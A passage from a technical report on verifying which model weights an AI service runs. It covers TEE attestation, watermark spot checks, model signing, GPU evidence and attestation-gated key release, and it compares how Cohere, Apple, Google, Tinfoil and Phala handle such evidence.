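Hashing at startup is also unsafe if the program hashes a file on disk and then reads the file again to load it, because a malicious host can supply the approved weights for the first read and different ones for the second. For the parties' private inputs, Duddu and He prevent this by hashing the copy that is already in the TEE's protected memory. When data is too large to fit there, the program can check each piece as it reads it, as *PAL*M* (2026), a system for attesting properties of generative models, does with large datasets.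 Modelwrap also does this, using dm-verity to check every read.

### Spot checks of random layers

Hashing all the weights is impractical on a phone, where the secure part of the processor may have only 10 to 32 MB of memory. *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) checks random samples instead. It is for a manufacturer that installs a model on its devices and wants to stop resellers from replacing it.

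A language model is a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Before shipping the device, the manufacturer slightly adjusts each layer's weights to embed a watermark, a hidden pattern of about 20 bits. The pattern appears only when somebody feeds the layer certain secret inputs and multiplies its output by a secret table of numbers. A timer in the TEE starts a check after every 100 tokens of output. The TEE chooses a few layers at random, copies them into protected memory, runs the secret inputs through them and reads the patterns. If any bit is wrong, the model is blocked.

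The chance of missing an altered layer follows from counting. If an attacker has altered t of the model's n layers and each check samples k of them, the probability that one check finds nothing is

C(n − t, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For Qwen3-8B, a model with 36 layers, Zhang and colleagues sample four at a time. If an attacker has altered four layers, a single check misses them with probability 35,960 / 58,905, or 0.61. Ten checks, which cover 1,000 tokens, all miss them with probability 0.0071. The odds are worse for smaller changes. By the same formula, an attacker who alters only one layer escapes ten checks about 31% of the time. Short answers may also be finished before any check catches the change.

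In a test on Llama 3 8B, the researchers retrained four of its 32 layers, and all four failed the check. Models without the watermark matched 56% to 81% of the bits and never passed. On an eight-core Arm processor, the checks increased the time per token by an average of 9.3% for models stored at 4 bits per weight and 8.3% for those at 8 bits. Running the whole model inside the TEE instead increased it by 473% and 626%, respectively.

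This design would not transfer easily to an AI service. Zhang and colleagues assume that the device's operating system is trustworthy and reports any change to the memory that holds the model. The operator of an AI service controls the server's operating system, so it could keep an approved copy of the model for the checks and use a different one to answer customers. The watermark is also weaker evidence than a hash, because a change too small to disturb the hidden bits would pass the check. Embedding the watermark alters the weights, so the marked model no longer matches the hash of the publisher's file.

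### A publisher's signature

The designs described so far compare weights with a reference value, but someone has to vouch for that value. A model's publisher can do so with OpenSSF Model Signing, a specification from the Open Source Security Foundation. Google (2025), in a post about the April 2025 release of the signing software, points out that nobody can detect tampering just by looking at the weights.

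The publisher's software hashes each file of the model, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. A downloader repeats the hashing and checks the signature. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the software can hash large files in pieces, and that the manifest can carry other details such as the model's version and training data. CoSAI (2026), an industry coalition on AI security, lists three main kinds of claim about a model, two of which are integrity and provenance claims. An integrity claim ties the model's digest to the signer's identity, and a provenance claim also describes the process that produced the model.

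Checking a model's signature can show that the model is unaltered at that moment, but not necessarily afterwards. HiddenLayer, a security company, says that signing assures users that a model remains unaltered from its original form, but Tinfoil objects that a malicious hypervisor could alter the disk after the check. With an AI service, the operator downloads the model and checks the signature, so customers have to trust that it did so and then served the same files.

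A publisher's signature is still useful alongside attestation, because a hash tree shows that a server can read only certain weights but not who published them. The signed list of file hashes can't be compared directly with the hash tree's root, which is computed over a packed disk image. Somebody has to build the image from the signed files and compare its root with the one in the server's configuration.

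### Joining the GPU's evidence to the CPU's

Large models run mainly on GPUs, which hold the weights and do most of the arithmetic. A TEE in the CPU doesn't protect the GPU's memory or the connection between the two. NVIDIA therefore added a confidential mode to its GPUs, starting with the H100 generation. NVIDIA has published few details, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) pieces together how the mode works from patents, open-source drivers and original experiments.

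The verifier of the GPU's evidence is usually a program inside the confidential virtual machine. The exchange runs as follows:

1. The verifier sends the GPU a nonce and collects its certificates, which lead from the GPU's own identity key back to NVIDIA. It asks an NVIDIA service whether any of them have been revoked.
2. The GPU signs a report with an attestation key. It derives this key from a secret fused into the chip and from measurements of its firmware, much as a DICE device does.
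3. The verifier checks the signature and reads the versions of the driver and of the card's built-in firmware from the report. It then downloads NVIDIA's signed reference values for those versions.
4. It compares them with the report's 64 measurement records. If every record matches, the virtual machine can put the GPU to work.

NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its reference-value service lists what these records cover: the hardware's configuration, its firmware, its state during and after startup, and the small programs that the driver loads onto the chip. The list does not include the model's weights. A GPU's report therefore shows that the chip is genuine, runs approved firmware and is in confidential mode, but not which model it is running.

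The report doesn't directly cover the GPU driver either, according to an answer in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* The driver runs on the CPU, inside the virtual machine. It also opens the encrypted session with the GPU, so a false driver could undermine everything the GPU reports. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* therefore recommends Secure Boot, which refuses to load drivers without an approved signature. A launch measurement that includes the driver serves the same purpose. Intel (2026) warns that GPU evidence alone is not a complete solution.

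Designers join the two kinds of evidence in three main ways.

In Tinfoil's system, the measured software in the virtual machine checks each GPU during startup and halts if one fails. The customer sees only the CPU's report. Because that report covers the software that made the check, a running server implies that its GPUs passed.

On AMD processors, a virtual machine can put data of its choice in a field of the CPU's report (*AMD SEV-SNP*, 2026). *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) uses the equivalent field on Intel processors to bind the GPU's attestation output to the CPU's report. One signature then covers both, so swapping in another GPU's report later would break the signature.

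With Intel's verification service, the virtual machine collects the CPU and GPU reports separately and submits them together. Intel checks the CPU's report, forwards the GPU's to NVIDIA, and returns one signed result with a section for each. A single request can cover eight GPUs. If NVIDIA's service is down, Intel issues no result, although customers can install a local verifier that depends less on that service. *C8s* (2026), a design for clusters of confidential servers, also has a service check both reports, with the CPU as the anchor of trust.

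The largest models don't fit on one GPU. Kimi K2's 554 GB would need at least seven 80 GB H100s. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 doesn't protect NVLink, the direct connection between GPUs, so confidential traffic between them has to go through the host in encrypted form. NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, encrypts NVLink. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a protected path for the weights on a Blackwell server, from the CPU to the memory of every GPU.

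Estimates of the slowdown from confidential mode vary widely. In *EnclaveX*, Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) ran an 8-billion-parameter model on an H200 and found an overhead of 63% in tokens per second, which fell to 35% as they increased simultaneous requests to 64. Duddu and He cite earlier benchmarks with overheads below 7%. Much of the overhead comes from encrypting transfers between the CPU and the GPU, which adds proportionally more time for a small model with short prompts, as in the *EnclaveX* test.

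GPU evidence can also fail for harmless reasons. GPUs of the H100's generation can permanently switch off a faulty memory channel and keep working. This changes the chip's measurements, and NVIDIA warned customers that older drivers did not recognize the change and would fail attestation. Like the brewery's firewall, a service that cut off every machine that failed attestation would sometimes cut off a healthy one.

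### After the weights reach the GPU

None of the server designs above measures the weights again once they are in GPU memory. Modelwrap uses dm-verity to check them only as they are read from disk. The Trusted Model Environment reuses the digest from startup. A new GPU report, even with a fresh nonce, contains no measurement of the weights. The time-of-check gap for the weights therefore lasts as long as the server runs, which may be weeks.

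During that time, isolation has to keep the weights from changing. In confidential mode, a firewall in the GPU blocks the host from the protected part of the GPU's memory, which the H100 does not encrypt. Gu and colleagues tested a related barrier by reading the H100's entire 16 MB space of control registers from the host. Only 1,042 of about 4.2 million reads, or 0.02%, returned a value other than zero or an error. NVIDIA doesn't document those registers, so Gu and colleagues could not tell whether they pose a risk. They asked the company why it leaves them open.

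The firewall doesn't protect against software inside the virtual machine. Schambach and colleagues point out that on Kubernetes, the standard system for managing server clusters, an administrator can often open a command line inside a running confidential virtual machine, with full control over it. They are concerned about stolen data, but such an administrator could also load a different model onto the GPU without changing the launch measurement. *EnclaveX* adds a measured kernel module that hashes the running application, and a separate service gives decryption keys only to an application that passes. This keeps the keys from the administrator, but it doesn't measure weights that are already on the GPU. A stricter remedy is to approve only images that have no such command line.

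Hashing the weights on the GPU could make repeated checks fast enough to be practical. *Sentry* (2025) notes that modern GPUs can move more than 700 GB per second within their own memory, so reading 80 GB would take about a tenth of a second, plus the time for hashing. One of its methods copies all the layers into a single block, which doubles the memory required. Another hashes each layer in place and combines the results. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes GPU hashing for frequent checks and runs it inside an Intel confidential virtual machine so the host can't tamper with them. An intruder who controls the software in that virtual machine could still falsify the result.

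*SILK* (2026) goes further and checks data continuously. It is designed for chips that run models with only a few bits per weight and keep them in memory that an attacker might alter. The chip verifies a short authentication code for each segment of the weights as it reads them, and accepts a calculation's results only after the check passes. To avoid storing the codes separately, *SILK* hides them in the lowest bits of the weights by rounding some numbers differently. This makes the stored weights differ slightly from the originals, so their reference value has to come from the version that contains the codes.

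## Which AI services let customers check what is running?

Modelwrap shows that a service can tie its evidence to particular model weights. Of the services described below, only Tinfoil clearly documents such a link. Cohere, Apple and Google also run models on attested servers, but they designed those systems mainly to assure customers that nobody else can read their prompts, which requires different evidence.

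### Privacy and identity

A proof of privacy has to show that the software on the server cannot store, log or forward what customers send it. The weights usually matter little, because they are numbers that the software multiplies, and loading different ones gives it no new way to send data out. The main exception is a model that can use tools such as web search, because its weights influence what leaves the server. For a model without tools, a verifier concerned only with privacy needs to check only the firmware, the operating system and the inference software.

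A proof of the model's identity also has to cover the weights and the serving configuration. If it covers only the inference software, the operator can load a weaker model under the same name. The customer's prompts stay private and the attestation check passes, but the responses come from the wrong model. Conversely, a server could prove exactly which weights it runs while its software copies every prompt to a log.

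All three companies say their aim is privacy. Cohere's *Security Model* sets the goal that neither Cohere, the cloud provider nor the model's developer can read a customer's prompts and responses. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* (2024) introduces a system "designed specifically for private AI processing". Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) promises that no one but the user, not even Google, can access the user's data.

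### Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted

Cohere, a Canadian AI company that sells to businesses, launched the encrypted version of its Model Vault on September 16, 2026 (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*). Each customer gets a dedicated deployment in a confidential virtual machine with an NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode. Cohere's *Supported Models* lists several of the company's own models and open models from Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Alibaba and Mistral. Each model runs on a single 80 GB H100, so no traffic has to cross the unprotected link between H100s, but the largest models don't fit on one.

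According to Cohere's *Calling an Encrypted Vault over the API*, every request to the vault must go through a proxy that runs on the customer's side, either as a separate program or as part of a Python package. The proxy encrypts requests with Oblivious HTTP, a standard that keeps the machines relaying a request from reading it.

On AMD processors, Cohere uses the background-check pattern, with the proxy as both relying party and verifier. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes how a connection works:

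1. At startup, the vault's confidential virtual machine generates an encryption key pair. The private key stays in protected memory.
2. The proxy sends the vault a new nonce.
3. The vault returns its public key with fresh evidence that answers the nonce and covers both the CPU and the GPU.
4. The proxy checks the CPU's evidence against AMD's certificates. For the GPU, it asks NVIDIA's attestation service to compare the measurements with NVIDIA's reference values, then checks NVIDIA's signature on the verdict.
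5. The proxy compares the results with a policy that lists the approved measurements. It also confirms that debugging is off, because a debugger could read the protected memory.
6. It confirms that the evidence covers the public key. Otherwise, someone between the two could pass along genuine evidence with a key of their own and read the prompt.
7. Only now does the proxy encrypt the prompt with the public key and send it. The load balancer can see which model the request names, but it cannot read the prompt.

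A deployment may have several replicas, any of which can answer a prompt. Cohere's *Encryption & Key Management* explains that a virtual machine shares its private key only with other virtual machines that have passed attestation, so a replica that can decrypt the prompt must also have passed attestation.

On Intel processors, Cohere uses the passport pattern. The vault sends its evidence to Intel Trust Authority, Intel's verification service, and receives a signed token that it can show to any proxy. Intel supplies the nonce, so the proxy never sends the vault a challenge and instead relies on the token expiring within a few minutes.

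According to Cohere's documentation, the proxy verifies the vault at the start of each session and again whenever the encryption key changes. At launch, Kerner had found it unclear whether verification happens once at startup or on every request. Each response also carries a certificate that the customer can keep for an audit, which Cohere describes as proof of the environment that served the response. The signature on an inference receipt of the kind that Duddu and He built also covers the model's digest, the inputs and the output.

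#### What the registers pin

The AMD version runs on Microsoft's Azure cloud. There the processor's launch measurement covers only a layer of Azure firmware, which runs inside the confidential virtual machine and provides a virtual TPM. The virtual TPM's registers record everything that starts afterwards, and the processor's signed report vouches for the keys that sign those registers. Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* lists what each one holds:

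| Register | What it pins |
|---|---|
| PCR4 | The boot chain, including the kernel |
| PCR5 | The disk's partition table |
| PCR8 | The container policy and the virtual machine's configuration |
| PCR9 | The kernel command line and the temporary file system used at startup |
| PCR11 | Every section of the kernel's boot file, which identifies the operating system image |

The command line in PCR9 contains the root hash of the main file system, which dm-verity enforces. The container policy in PCR8 limits which containers and processes may run. On Intel, the MRTD register holds the measurement of the first firmware. Four more registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3, cover the firmware's configuration, the kernel, the operating system and finally the workload, such as the inference software and its configuration.

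Cohere does not list a hash of the weights among the contents of any register. However, *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* states that any change to the vault image, model or configuration changes the measurements. Taken literally, this means the measurements cover the weights, but the FAQ answer does not explain how.

Attestation could cover the weights in at least two ways. The weights could be part of a container image that the policy identifies by its hash, or they could sit on a separate disk whose root hash appears in the measured configuration, as in Tinfoil's system. But if the approved software downloads whatever Cohere's storage holds under a given model name, the registers would match no matter which weights it downloaded.

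Cohere publishes the measurements of each approved workload and says that outsiders can rebuild the software from source and get the same measurements. A customer who wants to verify the model can try to trace one of the registers to a hash of the weight files. Without that link, a successful check proves which software is running, but the customer still has to trust Cohere about which model it is. For Cohere's own closed models, even that link would show only that the weights had not changed.

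#### Who approves the software

Cohere writes the policies that contain the reference values and publishes them in a public repository called Integritee. On AMD, the proxy downloads them from there and accepts only releases signed by the repository's release process and recorded in a public log. Cohere would therefore have trouble giving one customer a special policy without leaving a public trace. It can still approve a new build, which the proxy will accept once the build's policy is signed and logged. Customers can track such changes by recording the policy's version and hash, which appear in the attestation result.

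The value of attestation depends on whether outsiders can read the code. Cohere's documentation says that the vault image, the container policy and the workload are already open source. Kerner reported at launch that the company planned to open-source the full serving stack, so at least part of it may have been closed then. Some firmware from the hardware makers and the cloud platform remains closed. Attestation can prove which version of that firmware is running, but customers cannot inspect what it does.

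Cohere also wrote the proxy. The example command in its documentation fetches the newest version by default, and the company advises production customers to fix a specific version so that the verifier changes only when they choose. Cohere offers to host the proxy for demonstrations, but warns that the customer must then trust Cohere with that layer. The green shield in the Model Vault app cannot replace the proxy's check, because nothing ties the displayed details to the customer's actual connection.

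### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

When an AI request is too demanding for an Apple device's own chip, the device sends it to Private Cloud Compute (PCC). As the relying party, the device decides whether to trust a server before sending it anything. Willison (2024) quotes Apple's original promise that devices will send data only to servers that can "cryptographically attest to running publicly listed software". Apple also promised to publish the software image of every production build and to list the releases in a log that nobody can alter without detection. Researchers can therefore examine the approved software itself, not just its hash.

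PCC originally ran only on Apple's own chips in Apple's own data centers. In June 2026, the company extended it to Google Cloud, using Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains how the company adapted its protections to hardware that it neither makes nor houses:

- Apple keeps a cryptographically verifiable ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the PCC fleet. Entries can be added to it but not changed or removed.
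- For components that could leak user data if compromised, the software attestation rests on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. A flaw in one vendor's chip should then not be enough to fake a healthy report.
- A separate confidential virtual machine holds the attested keys, away from the software that handles outside requests.

Apple still decides which software its devices accept, and it promised to publish all the binaries for the Google Cloud version too. Google Cloud says the two companies built an open-source host stack, the software underneath the virtual machines, so that outsiders can also inspect that layer. Apple introduced the protections gradually during a summer preview, so early users did not have the full set. Apple (2026) has also released a report with the accounting firm Ernst & Young on security controls for the provisioning system that prepares PCC's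 machines, covering May 2025 to April 2026.

The models on these servers are Apple's own, built with technology from Google's Gemini family. Apple's announcement of the expansion describes the software and hardware in some detail but does not mention measuring the weights. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' published documents, recorded a new table of contents for Apple's PCC security guide. One chapter covers "cloud-distributed assets" and settings that can change a server's behavior while it is running. If Apple delivers weights as cloud-distributed assets, the evidence identifies them only when it lists each asset's hash.

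This matters less to an iPhone owner than to a business customer, because the owner never chose a model by name and so has no claim to check. It would matter to a researcher who suspected that Apple had swapped in a weaker model. That researcher would need a published hash of the weights as well as one of the software image.

### Google's Private AI Compute

Google's system for Pixel phones serves a similar purpose, but Google does more of the checking itself. The frontend servers run in AMD's TEEs. The Gemini models run on Google's own AI chips (TPUs), in a hardened platform that Google describes as comparable to a TEE. Google publishes the hash of each server program in a public ledger before the program handles any traffic.

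The security firm NCC Group reviewed the system for Google. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on it, though AMD's confidential computing platform and the phone apps were outside their scope. In their report, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, trace how a phone comes to trust a server:

1. The phone's software contains a public key and encrypts its data so that only the holder of the matching private key can read it.
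2. A Google service called Keystore holds that private key. It decrypts data for a frontend server only if the server presents an authorization token.
3. Another Google service, Borg Prime, issues the token after checking the server's attestation evidence.

In this chain, Borg Prime is the verifier. The phone relies on Google's check, which compares the evidence with internal reference values. As of November 2025, Google planned to let outside experts inspect the evidence in a future release.

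Anderson and colleagues concluded that the design protects users well against a rogue employee, but not against Google as a company. Google could make Borg Prime issue a token to an altered frontend server that copied user data elsewhere. They consider this unavoidable, because Google also designs the TPUs and could build a leak into the hardware. That is a reasonable defense of the system as a privacy measure, but it is less helpful to a customer who wants to know which model answered, because the company that could substitute a model also judges the evidence.

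Google's security document describes the ledger as a list of program hashes and does not mention weights. Other parts of the system also affect the answers. Anderson and colleagues describe a group of servers that filters each of the model's responses, for example to remove copyrighted content. In September 2026, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced a persistent memory. *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes this memory as following users across their devices. Two people could then get different answers from identical weights because the system stores different information about them.

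### Tinfoil and Phala

Tinfoil and Phala both sell access to models through TEEs, but their evidence covers different things.

Tinfoil's evidence covers the weights through the root hash in its configuration file. Tinfoil says a developer who changes the model must replace both the revision and the root hash in that file and publish a new release, so a customer who checks the evidence can detect the switch. Model repositories usually contain the tokenizer and chat template as well as the weights, so the same root hash often covers those too.

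Phala's *Attestation* describes how customers can check the software on a gateway, the server that receives their requests. The customer sends a nonce (a value used only once) and gets back a report signed by an Intel processor. The report identifies the gateway's software by source code revision and image hash, and lists the gateway's public keys for encrypting traffic and signing receipts. The customer can verify the report locally or with Phala's public tool, then compare the software with a release they trust. A later receipt is valid only if its signature matches one of the listed keys.

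This is good evidence that a particular gateway handled a request, but the attestation report has no field for the weights. If the gateway passes requests to a model on another machine, that machine needs its own evidence, linked to the gateway's receipt.

### The main commercial APIs

Most businesses access the leading models through the APIs of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each API returns a model name with its answer. As of December 2026, none of the three companies appears to give ordinary API customers signed evidence of the weights or software that produced the answer.

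Google does not appear to offer attestation for the Gemini API, judging by what it advertises. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) surveys Google Cloud's confidential computing products as of June 2026. It covers attested virtual machines with NVIDIA GPUs, Apple's use of Google Cloud, and a toolkit that lets an app check a server's attestation before sending it an encrypted prompt. All of these are for customers who run their own inference servers. The survey does not include attestation for the Gemini API, which would have been an obvious item to list.

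Gemini's hardware may be part of the reason. In November 2026, Google announced the TPU 8tx, which Google and AMD call the first cloud TPU system with hardware-enforced confidential computing. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* notes that Google's documentation still said customers could not attach TPUs to confidential virtual machines.

The evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic is less direct. Anthropic has published research on confidential inference, but that research doesn't give customers a service they can use. Kerner cites reports from September 2026 that NVIDIA, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton restricted their use of Anthropic's models after the company changed its data retention policy. The dispute was about privacy, but it suggests that even large customers were relying on Anthropic's policies instead of technical proof.

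Model developers can make special arrangements for evaluators. *Google DeepMind Seals Gemini Test to Protect Benchmarks* (Abdullahi, August 2026) describes a pilot that tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite while keeping both the benchmark and the weights confidential. The pilot was for evaluators and was not a feature of the Gemini API.

Customers who need proof of which model is running are mostly limited to open-weight models today. They can run OpenAI's GPT-OSS or Google's Gemma on an attested server and compare the weights with the published files, if the server's attestation evidence covers those weights. They cannot do this with either company's most capable models.

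### System prompts and a comparison

An API customer usually writes the system prompt and sends it with each request, but the operator could still add its own text. End-to-end encryption narrows that risk because nothing between the customer and the TEE can insert text into an encrypted prompt. Any added text must then come from inside the attested environment, and the attestation evidence covers it if it is part of a measured file.

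Apple and Google write the model's instructions in their consumer features, and users never see them. Neither company mentions a measurement of that text in its security announcements.

| Service | What the evidence covers | Who sets the reference values | Who verifies | Are the weights covered? | Is the system prompt covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Model Vault Encrypted | Firmware, kernel, file system, container policy, inference software, GPU firmware | Cohere; NVIDIA for the GPU | The customer's proxy on AMD, Intel Trust Authority on Intel; NVIDIA for the GPU | Cohere says so but does not explain how | Not stated; the customer's own prompt arrives encrypted |
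| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Publicly listed server software | Apple | The user's device | Not stated | Not stated |
| Google Private AI Compute | Server software, from startup code to applications | Google | Google's Borg Prime | Not stated | Not stated |
| Tinfoil | Firmware, kernel, configuration file and weights | Tinfoil; anyone can recompute the hash of a public model | The customer | Yes | Only text in the measured files |
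| Phala's gateway | Gateway software and its keys | The customer, from a release they trust | The customer, with Phala's tool if they wish | No | No |
| Main APIs of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Apparently no evidence for ordinary customers | Nobody | Nobody outside the company | No, only a model name | No |

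## How can weights be unlocked only on an approved server?

A model's owner can encrypt the weights and hand over the decryption key only after the requesting server's evidence has passed a check. Customers of an attested AI service make a similar check before they send a prompt. Releasing the key this way, known as key release, is the closest AI counterpart to admitting a device to a network, with the decryption key in place of the network credential. The encrypted weights can be stored on any disk because they are useless without the key, which is typically 32 bytes long.

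Key release suits owners whose models run on other people's machines. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes a company that spent millions of dollars training a specialized model and wants to license it to a customer. If the company hands over unencrypted weights, the customer can copy them and stop paying. The usual alternatives protect only one side. In NVIDIA's comparison, a hosted API protects the provider's model, while open weights on the customer's own machines protect the customer's data. A contract can forbid copying, but Pogorelec's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) points out that the builder has no technical way to enforce it once the weights leave its data center.

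### From signed policy to sealed key

OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM) in September 2026 as an open specification that has not yet reached version 1.0. Imran Siddique, the company's chief platform officer, explains it in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. Under the WCM, a builder owns the model, a custodian operates a key-release service called the key broker, and a customer operates the server. The server is the attester, and the broker is both verifier and relying party.

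1. The builder encrypts the weights and writes a manifest. It identifies the weights, lists the accepted measurements of the serving software and states what hardware evidence a server must supply. The builder and the custodian both sign it.
2. The custodian sets the broker to accept that particular manifest. Otherwise, anyone could write a more lenient manifest, sign it with their own keys and present it with valid signatures.
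3. The customer starts the serving software in a TEE and asks the broker for a challenge. The broker replies with a nonce that works only once.
4. The server produces CPU evidence and, if the policy requires it, GPU evidence. The evidence covers the nonce, the measurement of the running software and a temporary public key, called the transport key. The matching private key stays in the TEE.
5. The broker checks the certificates, the signatures, the nonce and whether the manufacturer has revoked anything. It also looks for the measurement in the manifest's list.
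6. If everything passes, the broker encrypts the model key with the transport key and sends it. This is called sealing, because only the TEE that produced the evidence can open the result.
7. The server decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts to answer requests.

The transport key prevents a relay attack, as the public-key check in Cohere's proxy does. A thief with an ordinary computer could pass the broker's nonce to an approved server and forward that server's genuine evidence to the broker, but only the approved server could open the sealed message the broker sends back.

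### One changed measurement

OPAQUE publishes a small, runnable example that creates a manifest, signs it with both keys and makes two requests to the broker, each with a fresh nonce. The first request contains the approved measurement, and the second contains a different one, representing a modified serving stack. In Siddique's run, with version 0.28.2 of OPAQUE's software kit, the broker released the key for the first request and refused the second with the reason "measurement not in accepted_measurements". Like AuRA's verifier, the broker would also refuse a server with a security patch if nobody had added the patched version's measurement to the list.

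The example tests only the broker's logic, because the broker and server run in one ordinary Python process, the evidence is synthetic, and the model key is a placeholder. The public test suite is also limited. Its 91 cases, in four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10, cover manifest signatures, release decisions, custody while the model is running and the lineage of derived models. All 91 pass, but their CPU evidence traces back to made-up certificates instead of AMD's or Intel's, and the suite skips cryptographic verification of GPU evidence. Code that accepted a forged GPU report could therefore still pass every case. The Agentic AI Foundation article describes the run as a self-test, not independent certification.

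OPAQUE says it has also tried the exchange on real hardware, including an H100 GPU and AMD and Intel machines in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. It also says two independent builds of the software kit produced identical output across 5,948 files. This doesn't show how either build would handle a forged report. Pogorelec notes that builders who want to rely on the hardware checks have to test them on the machines they plan to use.

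### Renewing the lease

A server that passes once could hold the key for months, leaving the same time-of-check gap as in device attestation. Under WCM, the server must renew its authorization at a set interval. If it misses a renewal, it must stop serving and wipe the key. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments*, a September 2026 guide to running AI on or near the devices that produce the data, similarly makes each release temporary, so the authorization lapses if new evidence from the machine stops matching what was approved.

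The lease depends on the server's cooperation. The broker can refuse a renewal but can't delete anything inside the TEE, so the approved software has to carry out the wipe. The software also has to stop serving, because wiping the key alone would achieve little while the decrypted weights remained in GPU memory. Siddique cautions that a status change in a Python program does not prove that the memory has been erased. The software also needs a clock that the customer can't slow, since a slowed clock would make the lease last longer than the builder intended.

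Renewal works best when the change happens on the broker's side, for example when the builder withdraws approval of a version with a newly discovered bug. It is less useful against an intruder who takes over the approved program while it runs. If the evidence contains only launch measurements, a new report will contain the same values as the old one, so the broker will renew the lease.

A shorter lease makes revocation faster but broker outages more disruptive. With a one-hour lease, a withdrawn approval takes effect within an hour, but if the broker is down for more than an hour, every server that depends on it can stop. A factory or a ship with an unreliable connection may need a much longer lease. Microsoft says disconnected sites cannot rely on live revocation and must verify and enforce policy locally. A local verifier can do this, but it has only the approvals and revocations it received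 before the connection failed. Microsoft advises deferring or revalidating risky operations where the hardware can't protect the assets or supply acceptable evidence.

### NVIDIA's division of duties

NVIDIA's reference architecture, a blueprint for running proprietary models on customers' machines, uses much the same exchange. It has versions for confidential virtual machines and for Kubernetes clusters. In the virtual machine version, the model provider supplies both the entire system image and the encrypted weights. According to NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the provider also places the model key and the release policy in a key-management system on the customer's premises. The operator launches the image, and an on-site verifier checks its CPU, GPU and software evidence against a fresh nonce. A key broker releases the key only after confirming the requester's identity and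 the verifier's result.

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* assigns each party its duties and lists what that party should not be able to reach:

| Party | Controls | Trusted for | Should not have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Weights, system image, key-release policy | Defining the approved software | The customer's infrastructure, stored data or operational logs |
| Data owner (the customer) | Approved users, rules for handling and keeping data | Deciding what data may enter and what the service may log | Unencrypted weights or model keys |
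| Platform operator | Host machines, firmware, network, storage | Keeping the service available and launching it correctly | Unencrypted weights, model keys or decrypted memory |
| Supplier of the confidential-computing software | Attestation client, measurement tools, GPU setup | A correct implementation and prompt patches | Production keys, unless it also runs the key-release service |
| Application developer | Gateway, prompt handling, user permissions | Following the customer's data rules | Unencrypted weights or model keys |
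| Key-release authority | Reference values, verifier policy, key-management system | Applying the policy correctly and keeping an audit record | Administrator access to the host or virtual machine, by default |

The separation holds only if all software that handles secrets runs inside the attested environment. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* applies this rule to anything that can read the weights, the prompts, the responses or the model's intermediate results. A gateway that decrypts prompts before passing them on would therefore need attestation.

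The system image contains the inference server and the few programs that support it, and remote login is disabled. This closes the command-line route that Schambach and colleagues found on Kubernetes. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* allows emergency access only with separate approval. A change to the kernel, a driver, the inference server or its configuration alters the measurements, and somebody has to record and approve the new values before the production keys become available again.

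The architecture includes tests that an installation should pass before it goes into service. In NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests*, a server gets no key if its firmware, disk image or number of virtual processors differs from the approved build, or if its GPU is not in confidential mode. If a provider disables its own key, decryption should fail "during boot or startup", so a server that has already loaded the model can apparently continue until it restarts. WCM's lease is stricter on this point.

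NVIDIA says the design protects against a host administrator who reads the virtual machine's memory, a thief who looks for unencrypted weights on a disk, and anyone who attaches ordinary debugging tools. It also lists what the design does not protect against:

- a malicious system image from the model provider;
- vulnerable inference code inside the virtual machine;
- an application that logs users' prompts;
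- a compromised administrator of the attestation or key-release service;
- side channels, which leak secrets through effects such as timing;
- physical attacks.

The operator can also switch the machine off or block its network, since confidential computing does not guarantee availability.

The first item on the list is the customer's main risk, because the provider's image processes the customer's data. According to NVIDIA, the parties don't usually need unrestricted access to each other's source code. They can instead agree on measured builds, permitted network connections and logging rules, though sensitive deployments may still require a source review or an outside audit. Without a review or audit, the customer can confirm that the agreed image is running but has to trust the provider about what it does.

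The provider's main risk is the key-release administrator, because anyone who can add a measurement to the policy can approve a server that copies the weights. In this design, the key-management system is on the customer's premises. Confidential AI's system runs the key broker in a separate confidential virtual machine, which at least keeps the host's administrators from reading the keys inside it.

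Vulnerable inference code threatens both sides, and even a feature that works as intended can be a risk. Approved software can pass every check and still have a command that saves the model to an unencrypted file. Siddique therefore advises reviewing the serving application for any way weights or keys could get out.

### Several programs on one machine

The exchange becomes harder when one confidential virtual machine runs several programs. On Kubernetes, programs run in pods, which are groups of containers that start and stop together. In Confidential AI's system, c8s, each confidential virtual machine is a whole node, or machine in the cluster. Its launch measurement covers the software that starts containers but not the containers themselves, because nobody knows at launch which ones will run. Two pods running different programs on the same node therefore share the same launch measurement,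 and a broker that checked only this measurement would give either pod the other's key.

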